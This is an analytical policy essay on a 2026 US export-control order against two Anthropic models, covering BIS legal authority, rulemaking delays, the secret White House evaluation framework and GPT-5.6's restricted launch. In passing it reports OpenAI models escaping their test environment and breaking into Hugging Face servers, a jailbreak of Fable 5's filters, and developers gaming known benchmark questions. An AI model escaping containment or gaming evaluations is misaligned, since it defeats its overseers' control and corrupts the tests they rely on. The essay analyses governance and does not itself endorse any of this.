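The rule's wording also poses a problem for the government. BIS may require a licence for "specific exports", and all access by every non-American is hard to describe as specific. An official could reply that the letter specified two products, but that reading would let BIS turn a rule about a handful of countries into a global ban on anything a spy might want, including much ordinary software.

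Section 4817 better supports worldwide scope because it has no list of countries. But when the Secretary decides how strict a control should be, he must consider which countries already face restrictions, along with the likely end uses and users. Applying the same rule to Canada and China suggests that he gave these factors little weight, although an emergency may have left no time for finer distinctions.

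The military-intelligence rule lets the department act without first identifying an emerging technology, and section 4817 lets it act beyond the listed countries. The June order needed both powers. A court that examined each legal ground separately might find that the rule could not support an order so broad and that section 4817 could not support one so early.

The exemption of 26 June shows that the department could be more selective once it had two more weeks. According to Axios, Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place before he allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5.

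### What happened after earlier letters

Just Security describes is-informed letters as often being precursors to broader public restrictions. The best-known cases involving chips and software are more mixed.

| Product | Private letter | Public rule | Time between letter and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips for AI | August 2022 | October 2022 | Less than two months |
| Nvidia's H20 chip | April 2025 | None in 2025 | No rule to count to |
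| Chip-design software | May 2025 | None before the department withdrew the letters in July 2025 | No rule to count to |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | None before the department withdrew the order on 30 June 2026 | No rule to count to; order lasted 18 days |

The 2022 letters show how the system is supposed to work. The department used them to stop sales of particular chips to China. At first only the recipients knew the terms, but the department soon published more detailed controls that any chipmaker could read. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) recounts that these October rules went well beyond two companies' products and also covered chipmaking equipment, its components and the software for designing chips.

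In 2025 the letters worked more like bargaining positions. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the published limits on sales to China, so the April letter restricted a chip that the public rules allowed. The government agreed to license H20 sales later that year, and in July it withdrew its letters on chip-design software as part of a trade deal with China. Neither restriction became a general rule, so other companies learned little about what the government would permit next time.

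The June order resembles the 2025 cases more than the 2022 case. It ended after talks with the affected company, and the department did not turn it into a public control.

Four cases are too few to show how often a rule follows, and these are known because companies or reporters disclosed them. Officials may have sent many undisclosed letters, so nobody outside the government can work out what share led to rules. The known cases do suggest that a rule follows when officials are already preparing a general policy. In 2022 they were preparing broad controls on China's chip industry, and the letters let them start early. At the time of the June letter, they had no comparable policy on AI models in preparation, because the administration had abandoned the one it inherited.

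### The published control on model weights

On 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created the first export control on AI model weights, which BIS gave their own entry, 4E091, on the control list.

As Gibson Dunn explains, the entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations whose developers had not published the weights. BIS used computing power as a rough proxy for ability. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since a foreign government could download the open one instead.

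Companies needed a licence to send covered weights anywhere in the world, but the rule sorted destinations into three tiers and made large exceptions:

- the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Canada and Japan, faced almost no restriction;
- most other countries could receive weights from American and allied companies if they stored them in secure facilities;
- China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could not receive them.

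BIS set the main compliance date for 15 May 2025, about four months after issuing the rule. Developers therefore had time to work out whether their next model would cross the published threshold and to prepare their security.

The rule had weaknesses as a safety standard. It relied on training compute, a crude measure that would not have captured a jailbreak like the one Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5. Excluding published weights was practical, since nobody can recall them, but it left a large part of the problem unaddressed. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work for published weights if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

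The AI Diffusion Rule never took full effect. In May 2025, the Trump administration stopped enforcing it and announced that it would scrap it, promising "a much simpler rule", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Seven Republican senators had argued that it burdened American companies and would push other countries towards cheap Chinese products.

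Thirteen months later, the same administration imposed stricter controls on two models. Under its June order, a Canadian could not query Fable 5. The abandoned Diffusion Rule controlled the transfer of weights, which customers don't receive when they query a hosted model. It would also have let an American developer keep weights in an approved Canadian data centre without a licence. The rule may have been too complicated, but developers could have complied with it.

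### Faster ways to publish a control

A full rule on the scale of the Diffusion Rule takes a long time to write, but BIS has a quicker public option in the *0Y521 series*, a holding category on the control list. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* explains that BIS created the series in 2012 to bring more structure to controls that the United States imposes without waiting for other countries. The series lets BIS restrict a previously unlisted commodity, software or technology because it gives the United States a military advantage.

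Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use the category for AI once it has identified the technical features that concern it. Every developer could then see which thresholds worried the government, and a rival of Anthropic with a similar model would know whether it needed a licence instead of guessing from press reports.

Officials may not have been able to write such an entry on 12 June. They had learned of the Amazon findings only the day before, and a badly drafted threshold could have covered harmless models or missed dangerous ones. This is a fair reason to start with a letter, but it becomes less persuasive as the weeks pass, because the 2022 controls show that BIS can publish a complicated rule within two months of sending letters, at least when it has done the groundwork. A 0Y521 entry would not settle whether remote use counts as an export either, so the department would still have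 to say how the control applied to hosted models.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule on remote access, but it was about chips and was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

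Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two licence requirements in the rule. The first covers advanced chips going into data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The second covers advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for many American-owned buyers.

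This use of export law is more conventional than the June order, since shipping a chip to Malaysia is plainly the export of an item. BIS restricted remote use by attaching conditions to the hardware, so it did not need to claim that a customer in Shanghai receives an export whenever the customer sends work to a server. The approach covers only computing power that depends on controlled chips, and it would not have stopped a foreign user from querying Fable 5 in an American data centre.

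The November rule also shows that once BIS has drafted a control, it can publish it almost as fast as it can send a letter. BIS filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on publication three days later. Section 4821 exempted BIS from having to invite comments first. Chip exporters got very little notice, but they and their competitors could all read the same terms. AI developers still had no equivalent text setting out when a hosted model would need a licence.

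## Why would a government act before it has written a standard?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can put a public export control into effect within days, so slow procedure cannot fully explain why the department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without publishing a standard. Officials may have acted first because they learned of the danger late, because a public threshold would have helped attackers, or because the first cases were too unusual to write a rule for. They may also have failed to prepare, or preferred to keep their discretion.

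### The developer knows first

A developer decides how much computing power to spend on training, but it cannot fully predict what the finished model will be able to do. Its own staff usually test the model first, and officials learn the results only if the developer shares them or lets the government run its own tests. Some abilities are discovered only after release, as when Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's filters within days. If a government had to write a complete rule before acting, it could not respond to an unforeseen danger until the rule was finished.

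US officials also depend on developers to volunteer what they know. S&P Global (2026) reports that at a House hearing in July, Rep. Ami Bera asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that BIS could limit the distribution of a model if its developer did not cooperate. That gives developers a reason to disclose but does not require them to.

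Late discovery only partly explains the June order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the government's change of policy to April, when Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. Officials had also helped test Fable before its release, so they learned from Amazon about Fable's filters rather than the abilities behind them.

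Kessler told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and said such assessments were CAISI's job. If CAISI finished that evaluation before 9 June, officials could have objected before the public got the model. If it started afterwards, it had about three days to complete the evaluation.

### Rules take months or years

The ordinary procedure for a major rule has several stages. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, work through them for a hypothetical AI regulator:

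1. The agency drafts the rule and sends it to the White House budget office, which can take up to 90 days to review it.
2. The public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and sometimes 180 for a complex rule.
3. The agency responds to the comments and writes the final version.
4. The budget office reviews the final version, for up to another 90 days.

The reviews and a 60-day comment period can together take eight months, not counting research or drafting. An AI regulator could not save much time on research, because courts strike down rules that lack evidence. Mark and Scher expect AI methods to advance faster than this process, so a measure of dangerous ability could be out of date by the time it became law.

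Federal rulemaking often takes years. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 16 rules it studied had taken about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The advocacy group Public Citizen calculated an average of 2.4 years for economically significant rules, rising to 3.8 years for those finalised in 2016, according to Safety+Health's *Public Citizen*. These figures are old and cover some of the most demanding rules, and the Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* warns against judging the system by its worst anecdotes. But even a rule that took only one year, if begun in April 2026, would have come far too late for a model released that June.

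*Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) adds a political reason not to wait. Agencies put off regulating a new technology until they have enough evidence to defend a rule, and by then the industry may be powerful enough to block it. The article proposes letting agencies impose a moratorium on a risky technology while they organise experiments to study the danger. The government would act before it had a standard, but it would have to use the moratorium to develop one.

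### The good-cause exception

US law already lets agencies issue rules faster in some cases. Under the *good-cause exception* in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), an agency can skip the usual notice and comment process if it finds that the process would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency must publish that finding and a brief statement of its reasons with the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) explains that courts interpret the exception narrowly and make the final decision on whether it applies.

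Courts usually want evidence of a specific harm that the ordinary procedure would cause. One appeals court let the Federal Aviation Administration issue immediate safety rules for helicopter tours in Hawaii after seven fatal accidents in nine months. An agency can take some time to prepare, but it cannot rely on an emergency created by its own delay. The same appeals court rejected another emergency claim from the FAA because the agency had waited two years before acting, while the Supreme Court did not object when health officials spent two months preparing an emergency rule on COVID-19.

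An agency in a hurry often issues an *interim final rule*, which takes effect on publication and invites comments afterwards. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) examined 116 such rules with major economic effects, all issued without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of them and asked for comments on all but one, but they did not follow 64 of the 116 (55%) with a final rule. Many of the 116 were pandemic measures, and some of those may no longer have been needed. Still, agencies often don't return to emergency measures, which is a reason to give those measures an end date.

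BIS did not need the good-cause exception in June because ECRA has its own exemption. The good-cause exception is still a useful comparison, because an agency that uses it can skip consultation but must publish the rule and give reasons.

### Could a public threshold help attackers?

Advance warning sometimes causes the harm that a government wants to prevent. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies government procedure, lists this in its Recommendation 83-2 among the typical grounds for good cause to skip advance notice. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, a court accepted that announcing a price freeze in advance could have set off a "massive rush to raise prices", according to the Congressional Research Service. Another court rejected a similar claim about construction projects, because builders plan projects long in advance and the agency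 had no evidence that builders could speed them up.

Announcing the shutdown of a hosted AI model in advance can give attackers time to misuse it. If officials announced on Friday that Fable 5 would go offline on Sunday, an attacker could spend Saturday using it to look for flaws in other people's software. This is a good argument against giving the public advance notice of a particular shutdown, but a weaker one against confidentially notifying the developer, which already knows how its model works.

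Publishing the general standard carries different risks. A detailed test could show hostile hackers which weaknesses the government considers most serious. Developers could also train a model to pass the known questions without making it any safer. The government has classified its benchmark for advanced cyber abilities, plausibly because of these risks.

The government could keep its test prompts secret but still state which abilities require safeguards, who decides whether those safeguards are good enough and how a developer can respond. Examiners can likewise publish a syllabus without the questions. Semafor points out that nobody approves medicines or tests the safety of cars by secret methods.

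The risk of gaming also does not explain why the government withheld material that was not classified. By early August 2026 it had finalized a voluntary process for early access to powerful models but decided not to publish the text. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said that the text being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. The official did not suggest that publication would help an attacker.

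### Rules, standards and rare cases

Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, offers a more general reason to wait in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which compares two ways of writing a law. A *rule*, such as "do not drive faster than 60 miles an hour", settles the details in advance. A *standard*, such as "do not drive at an unreasonable speed", sets a general test and leaves a court to work out the details after someone has acted. So Kaplow's "standard" is narrower than a *published standard*, which could take either form.

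A detailed rule costs more to write than a general standard because the government must work out the right answer beforehand, but a standard costs more to use because people have to guess what is reasonable and courts have to investigate each case. A rule is worth writing if the total savings from using it exceed the extra cost of drafting it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs $10 million more to write than a standard and saves $500,000 each time someone applies it. The rule pays for itself after 20 cases, or after 80 if the cases differ so much that it fits only one in four.

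Only a few companies build frontier models, and each new generation can differ from the last in its abilities, its safeguards and how customers use it. By Kaplow's reasoning, this makes the first few cases a poor basis for a detailed rule. For example, an exact threshold written for the Amazon jailbreak might have been useless against the next jailbreak.

This is probably the best theoretical defence of acting without a detailed rule, but it has two limits. First, developers would consult a rule before every release, even when the government never acted, so the number of interventions understates how often the rule would be used. Kaplow also finds that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily work out what it requires. Second, he was comparing two kinds of public law, so his argument doesn't support having no public test at all.

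Standards can also become more precise over time. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) considers how precedent changes legal commands. Once a court has decided that a certain speed was unreasonable on an icy road, the next driver knows a little more about what the law requires. AI developers could learn from early interventions in the same way, but only if the government published its decisions and its reasons.

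### Did officials neglect to prepare?

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, gave Politico a simpler explanation, relayed in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). He said officials had dismissed the risks, so they had done "no preparatory work" and had not hired the experts they needed. He called the result an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models could go ahead.

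Events in the weeks before the June order support part of this criticism. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) says that Trump delayed an executive order on voluntary reporting, saying he did not want to threaten the US lead over China. He then signed a reduced version that ruled out mandatory licensing. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that the administration reportedly cut the period for testing models before release from 90 days to 30 after lobbying. The administration had also dropped the AI Diffusion Rule a year earlier without replacing its control on model weights.

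Khan is hardly neutral, since he served the administration whose AI policies Trump reversed. But a good threshold is also hard to write. Even after two months of work, the August framework had no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" abilities, according to people who described it to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In late June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the administration did not seem to know which safety measures would satisfy it. Semafor's columnist compared AI models to the aeroplanes of the 1920s and thought there was nothing settled to hide yet.

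If they are right, the government was confused rather than secretive, which is compatible with Khan's explanation. The difficulty of the task might excuse a rough first draft in June, but it does not excuse starting late, and it is a reason to hire experts early. The government may have neglected this work and still faced a real emergency.

### Unwritten tests as bargaining power

An unwritten standard gives the executive branch bargaining power over a company, even if nobody intended this. A company that knows the rules can comply with them and refuse to do anything more, but one that doesn't know them has to keep officials happy.

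Tim Wu, a law professor, defends something similar in *Agency Threats* (2011). He argues that regulators can reasonably use informal threats instead of law when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear, but that such threats are much harder to justify in a settled industry. Brito (2014), replying to Wu, is more suspicious and notes that agencies often choose informal methods to avoid the reviews and other accountability measures that slow down formal ones. Frontier AI meets Wu's condition of rapid change, but the June order went beyond a threat because it took two products off the market.

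Several events since June are consistent with bargaining. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal". On 26 June, two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Industry representatives told Politico that they were reluctant to press the White House for clearer rules in case they faced export controls themselves. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies invited to the White House agreed to the August framework, while much of the industry did not know its thresholds.

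This shows that uncertainty gave the government influence over developers, but not that officials withheld the standard to get it. Companies would have been just as nervous if the administration had not decided what it wanted.

### What evidence would settle it?

The government's internal records would be the best evidence of why it acted before writing a standard. If officials did so because they discovered the danger late, CAISI's test reports from before 9 June should show no serious concern about Fable 5, and the messages of 11 and 12 June should show that the Amazon findings changed their minds. Evidence of neglect would include unfilled technical posts, requests for staff that senior officials refused, or warnings in April that nobody followed up. Draft thresholds from the spring would be evidence against Khan's explanation.

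Comparing companies would make bargaining easier to detect. If two developers had models with similar abilities and safeguards but only one faced restrictions, officials would need to explain the difference. Demands unrelated to the danger would be stronger evidence of bargaining. An example would be officials asking Anthropic for concessions in its dispute with the Pentagon before restoring Fable 5, though no such demand is publicly known.

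The government's later conduct is also evidence of why it acted early. If it was short of time in June, it should be willing to publish a standard and explain its decision once the pressure has eased. If it feared that developers would game a standard, it should publish everything except the sensitive details. Its refusal to release even the unclassified parts of the August framework fits neither explanation well. The refusal fits bargaining better, although routine official secrecy or embarrassment about an unfinished text could also explain it.

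### Is it worth giving two days' notice?

A hypothetical example shows when a government should warn a developer before acting. Suppose officials expect a model to cause $1 billion of harm for every week it stays online, after allowing for the chance that they are wrong. A shutdown would cost the developer and its customers $300 million a week. Officials can shut the model down immediately or give the developer two days to show that the officials are mistaken.

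Two days is two-sevenths of a week, so waiting costs about $286 million in expected harm. A mistaken shutdown that lasts 18 days, as the June order did, costs about $771 million. Notice pays if

chance that notice exposes a mistake × $771 million > $286 million.

For notice to be worthwhile, the chance that the officials are wrong and the developer can prove it within two days must therefore be more than about 37%. This is demanding because both things have to happen. If the officials think they are as likely to be wrong as right, two days must be enough to expose about three-quarters of mistakes. If they are more than 63% sure that they are right, notice is not worthwhile even if it would expose every mistake.

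In the real case, a short delay might have helped. CEPA, a policy institute, argues that the request behind the alarm amounted to asking the model to fix some code, which is routine work for defenders. Outside experts could have checked that claim quickly, though they could not have settled the officials' broader worry about what else Fable 5 might do without its filters.

The answer changes a great deal with the length of a mistaken shutdown:

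| Length of a mistaken shutdown | Cost of the mistake | Chance of exposing it needed for notice to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $129 million | Notice never pays |
| 7 days | $300 million | About 95% |
| 18 days | $771 million | About 37% |
| 36 days | $1.54 billion | About 19% |

Acting without warning is easier to justify when review is prompt. If a reviewer can correct a mistake within three days, officials should act at once and hold the hearing afterwards, but the developer has a much better claim to be heard first if a mistake could last for weeks.

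The calculation leaves out several things. Two days' notice would let customers keep using the model for that time, a benefit worth about $86 million. If the shutdown would end on the same date with or without notice, counting that benefit lowers the required chance from 37% to about 29%. The developer might also use the two days to fix the problem, so notice could help even when the officials are right. But attackers who hear about the shutdown could rush to use the model, making those two days worse than average. The calculation also omits cheaper options, such as blocking one risky function or limiting access to vetted customers.

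The harm estimate is the least certain input. If officials put it above $2.7 billion a week, waiting two days costs more than the entire 18-day mistake, so giving notice is never worthwhile. An official who fears a catastrophe could easily arrive at such a figure, perhaps correctly, but one could also choose it to avoid a hearing, so someone else needs to check the estimate afterwards.

Urgency can justify acting without a detailed rule, and sometimes without warning, but it does not by itself justify omitting reasons, a time limit or later review, because none of these has to delay the shutdown. Lutnick had time to write a letter on 12 June, and he could have added a short explanation and an expiry date. A review could have started the following week while the models were still offline. The Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of the administration, accepts that the action against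 Anthropic may have been legitimate but still wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts whenever the government restricts a model.

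## Has a standard been published since, and what have Congress and the public learned?

The White House finished a framework for reviewing frontier models around 1 August 2026, seven weeks after the June order. Officials went through it with selected companies but would not show it to the public. When a non-profit sued for the text, the government replied on 30 October that all 60 pages it had found were exempt from disclosure. The public knows about the framework mostly from the executive order behind it, leaks from people briefed on it, and a few answers officials gave to Congress.

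### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed the order on 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Federal Register printed the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified way to measure models and a voluntary way to work with their developers.

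The classified part is a benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, and agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model would not qualify just because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

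It is unclear exactly what the director determines. The order's grammar suggests that the director sets a threshold and that a model's score then determines whether it is covered. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* instead describes the order as letting the NSA decide whether each model qualifies. Unlike a threshold, which would apply equally to every developer, a case-by-case decision could single one out. Outsiders cannot tell which method the NSA uses.

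Under the voluntary framework, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it;
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early.

The 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model to trusted partners, though press reports often describe it as a review before public release. Just Security points out that Trump did not define a trusted partner, limit how long the partners' early access could last, or say when everyone else could use the model. It concludes that a model might never reach the public. That seems unlikely for companies that make money by selling access, but the order does not rule it out.

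### Why the disclaimer on licensing did not stop the June order

Section 3(c) of the order appears to rule out what happened ten days later. It states that nothing "in this section" should be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. In July a White House official cited the order as a bar on mandatory licensing, according to Axios.

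The wording, however, only prevents agencies from treating section 3 as a source of licensing power. Similarly, if a tenancy agreement said that nothing in its clause on pets allows subletting, the tenant could still sublet under another clause that allowed it.

Lutnick took his power from the Export Control Reform Act and the regulations under it, so he didn't need section 3. Section 5(a) also preserves any "authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". Presidents routinely include this clause in executive orders, so it doesn't suggest that anyone was already planning to use export controls. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so Anthropic could not have sued under section 3(c) even if Trump had worded it more broadly.

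The Center for American Progress calls the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of the disclaimer. That is legally wrong, but it fairly describes what developers experienced. A developer who read the disclaimer on 3 June would have expected to release its next model without permission, and the June order upset that expectation within days.

Trump also gave up very little by including the disclaimer. As Just Security explains, the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit system without a statute authorizing it, and Trump did not invoke one in the order.

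### GPT-5.6: a request instead of an order

OpenAI was the next company to release a model of similar power. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the model at the White House in early June. On 24 June Altman spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

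The next day, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios, the US government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

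OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June with around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the launch but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI put this more mildly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It called the arrangement a short-term step that should not become "the long-term default".

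OpenAI had already tested Sol, the most powerful version, against its own published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and produced some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not turn them into a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the policy's "Cyber Critical" threshold, though it acknowledged that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model. Both the threshold and the test were OpenAI's own, so officials had good reason to want a second opinion, but they did not publish a threshold of their own.

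The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a wide launch. A White House official denied it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

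GPT-5.6 went on general sale on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release began. In an interview that day, Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). He gave no details, so other developers learned very little from the talks and could not make the same changes in advance. He supported government testing provided that the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next release to go more smoothly because OpenAI now understood how to handle it.

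The request did less damage than the June order because OpenAI's customers had not yet built anything on GPT-5.6 and only had to wait for it. The June order took away a product that Anthropic's customers were already using.

### Licensing or a voluntary process?

In *de facto licensing*, no law requires developers to get permission to release a model, but they wait for it because they fear the consequences of going ahead. GPT-5.6 fits the first part. Altman had planned an open launch, and in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, he called the change "bad news" and attributed it to the government's request. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI agreed out of fear.

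The timing suggests that fear played some part. The request came less than two weeks after the June order, and Lutnick spoke to Altman the day before news of it broke. Kessler's remark to Congress in July about BIS's "tools" also suggests this. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

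Critics with different politics have reached similar conclusions. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who calls the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it "effectively a backdoor licensing regime".

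Some evidence also supports the administration's side. OpenAI described its own case as voluntary and had been working with officials on the release since before the June order. Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, and nobody has publicly suggested that officials threatened the company. A company might cooperate because it wants free expert testing, or because it would share the blame if its model helped someone attack a hospital.

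OpenAI said it chose a limited release because this was "the strongest path to broader availability". That could mean a cautious start would reassure customers and officials, or that the government might otherwise have blocked the model.

The best evidence would be a developer that refused a request and released its model without being punished, but no such case is publicly known. "De facto licensing" seems a fair description of what happened with GPT-5.6, because officials decided which customers could have the model and OpenAI waited to expand access. The Center for American Progress goes too far when it writes that the reported green light was "formalizing" government approval, because the report of a green light relied on an unnamed source and the White House denied it.

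Calling the arrangement voluntary also affects who has to answer for a delay. A developer refused a formal licence can ask the agency for its reasons, but if a company agrees to an informal request, the government can say it made no decision. The White House did this in July when it attributed the timing of the release entirely to OpenAI.

### Did any public text state the threshold?

In June, a developer could not have learned from any of the relevant public texts what level of risk would trigger an order. Executive Order 14409 left the threshold for a covered frontier model to a classified process that was not due to finish until August, and the military-intelligence rule had no threshold for AI models.

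Exceeding the computing threshold in California's SB 53 only brings a developer under the law. The developer then sets its own thresholds for catastrophic risk in the safety framework it must publish. A model far above the computing threshold can still be lawful to release. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, similarly concerns developers' safety protocols and incident reports.

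A developer could not have learned from either state law when the federal government would demand an export licence, and Lutnick cited neither in his letter. A company could have followed both laws and still received the June order.

### What is known about the framework

Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the August deadline. On 4 August, White House staff reviewed it with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, found it unclear whether the text was final, although the White House had declared it complete the day before. Companies that were not invited learned about it from the press.

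According to people briefed on the meetings, the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. Axios reported that it does not clearly define state-of-the-art capabilities or national security risks. If the leaks are accurate, the framework differs from Trump's executive order, which did not limit covered models to closed-source ones and asked for a threshold based on cyber abilities, not on national security risks in general. The classified benchmark may fill in the missing detail, but most developers cannot see that either.

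According to the leaks, officials would also keep a model in a high-security environment during the 30 days, log everyone who used it, and limit access by "employees". In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) takes this to mean that a company's own staff might be unable to use their model freely while the government examined it. But "employees" could also mean government employees, because the executive order requires protection against insider risk when officials have access. The two readings would affect a developer very differently, and the government could show which is right by publishing one sentence.

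Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for launch. This makes sense if the aim is to test the safeguards customers will encounter, but it would do less about dangers that arise during development. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their testing environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review just before launch could come too late to prevent an incident like that.

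Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) draws a different lesson from the same incident. On 26 August, about six weeks after the incident, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis. Companies and researchers trying to prevent a repeat could read both, but could not find out whether the government's framework tested for the same failure. The comparison isn't exact, since a report on a past attack reveals less about future government tests than the tests would. But it does show that organisations can publish a good deal about dangerous AI behaviour fairly quickly.

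Excluding open-weight models limits how much the framework can do. Some of the Chinese models that worry Washington most are open, and their developers have little reason to seek White House approval. Smaller American labs also told Nolan they worried that customers might prefer closed models that appeared to be "government-approved". The Daily Signal (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

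It also reported two defences of the secrecy: national security and the fact that the document was still evolving. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". In the executive order, Trump called for a classified benchmark but did not describe the framework as classified, which supports Chilson's distinction. The document's being unfinished is also a weak reason for secrecy, since agencies regularly publish drafts and revise them.

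The framework had still not been published when CBS News reported on it on 10 September, or when Conner (2026) examined it on 13 October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. Conner wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether a developer could share a model with foreign governments.

Judged by the five tests, the process is mixed for companies inside it and poor for everybody else. Invited companies have at least seen a standard, though it is vague. Government access is limited to 30 days, but there is no limit on how long a model can be restricted to trusted partners. There are no published reasons for choosing one partner over another. The order creates no enforceable rights, and there is no mention in the leaks of an independent appeal or compensation for a mistaken delay.

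### What Congress asked and what it learned

Two Democrats and two Republicans signed the letter that Representative Sam Liccardo's office published on 18 June. They asked Lutnick twelve questions, requested answers by 26 June and offered to hold a classified discussion if necessary, so secrecy alone would not have justified not replying. Neither Lutnick nor the four members appear to have published a reply.

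Some partial answers have emerged in other ways.

| What the members asked | What has become public |
|---|---|
| Did the department follow the interagency and public notice process for emerging technology? | Kessler testified that the order had no interagency review and needed none |
| What facts showed a risk of military-intelligence use? | No specific facts; Kessler referred to the government's own evaluation |
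| Which technical evaluations did the department rely on? | Kessler pointed to CAISI, without producing a report |
| Did it judge all models by the same standard? | An unnamed official told Axios that other models fell below the level of Mythos |
| What would it take to lift the requirement? | Three broad commitments by Anthropic, which Reuters saw in the withdrawal letter |
| Had other developers received similar letters? | None is publicly known; OpenAI received a request |

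Kessler answered in July at a budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to S&P Global, he said that the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but that an is-informed letter does not need their formal sign-off. He is probably right about letters sent under the military-intelligence rule.

Kessler's answer creates a problem for Lutnick's other legal ground, section 4817, which relies on several departments to identify emerging technologies. If no other department reviewed the June order, the government needs to show that the departments had identified these models earlier, which it has not done publicly. Kessler may have been talking only about sign-off for the letter itself. A member could have settled this by asking him when the departments identified the models.

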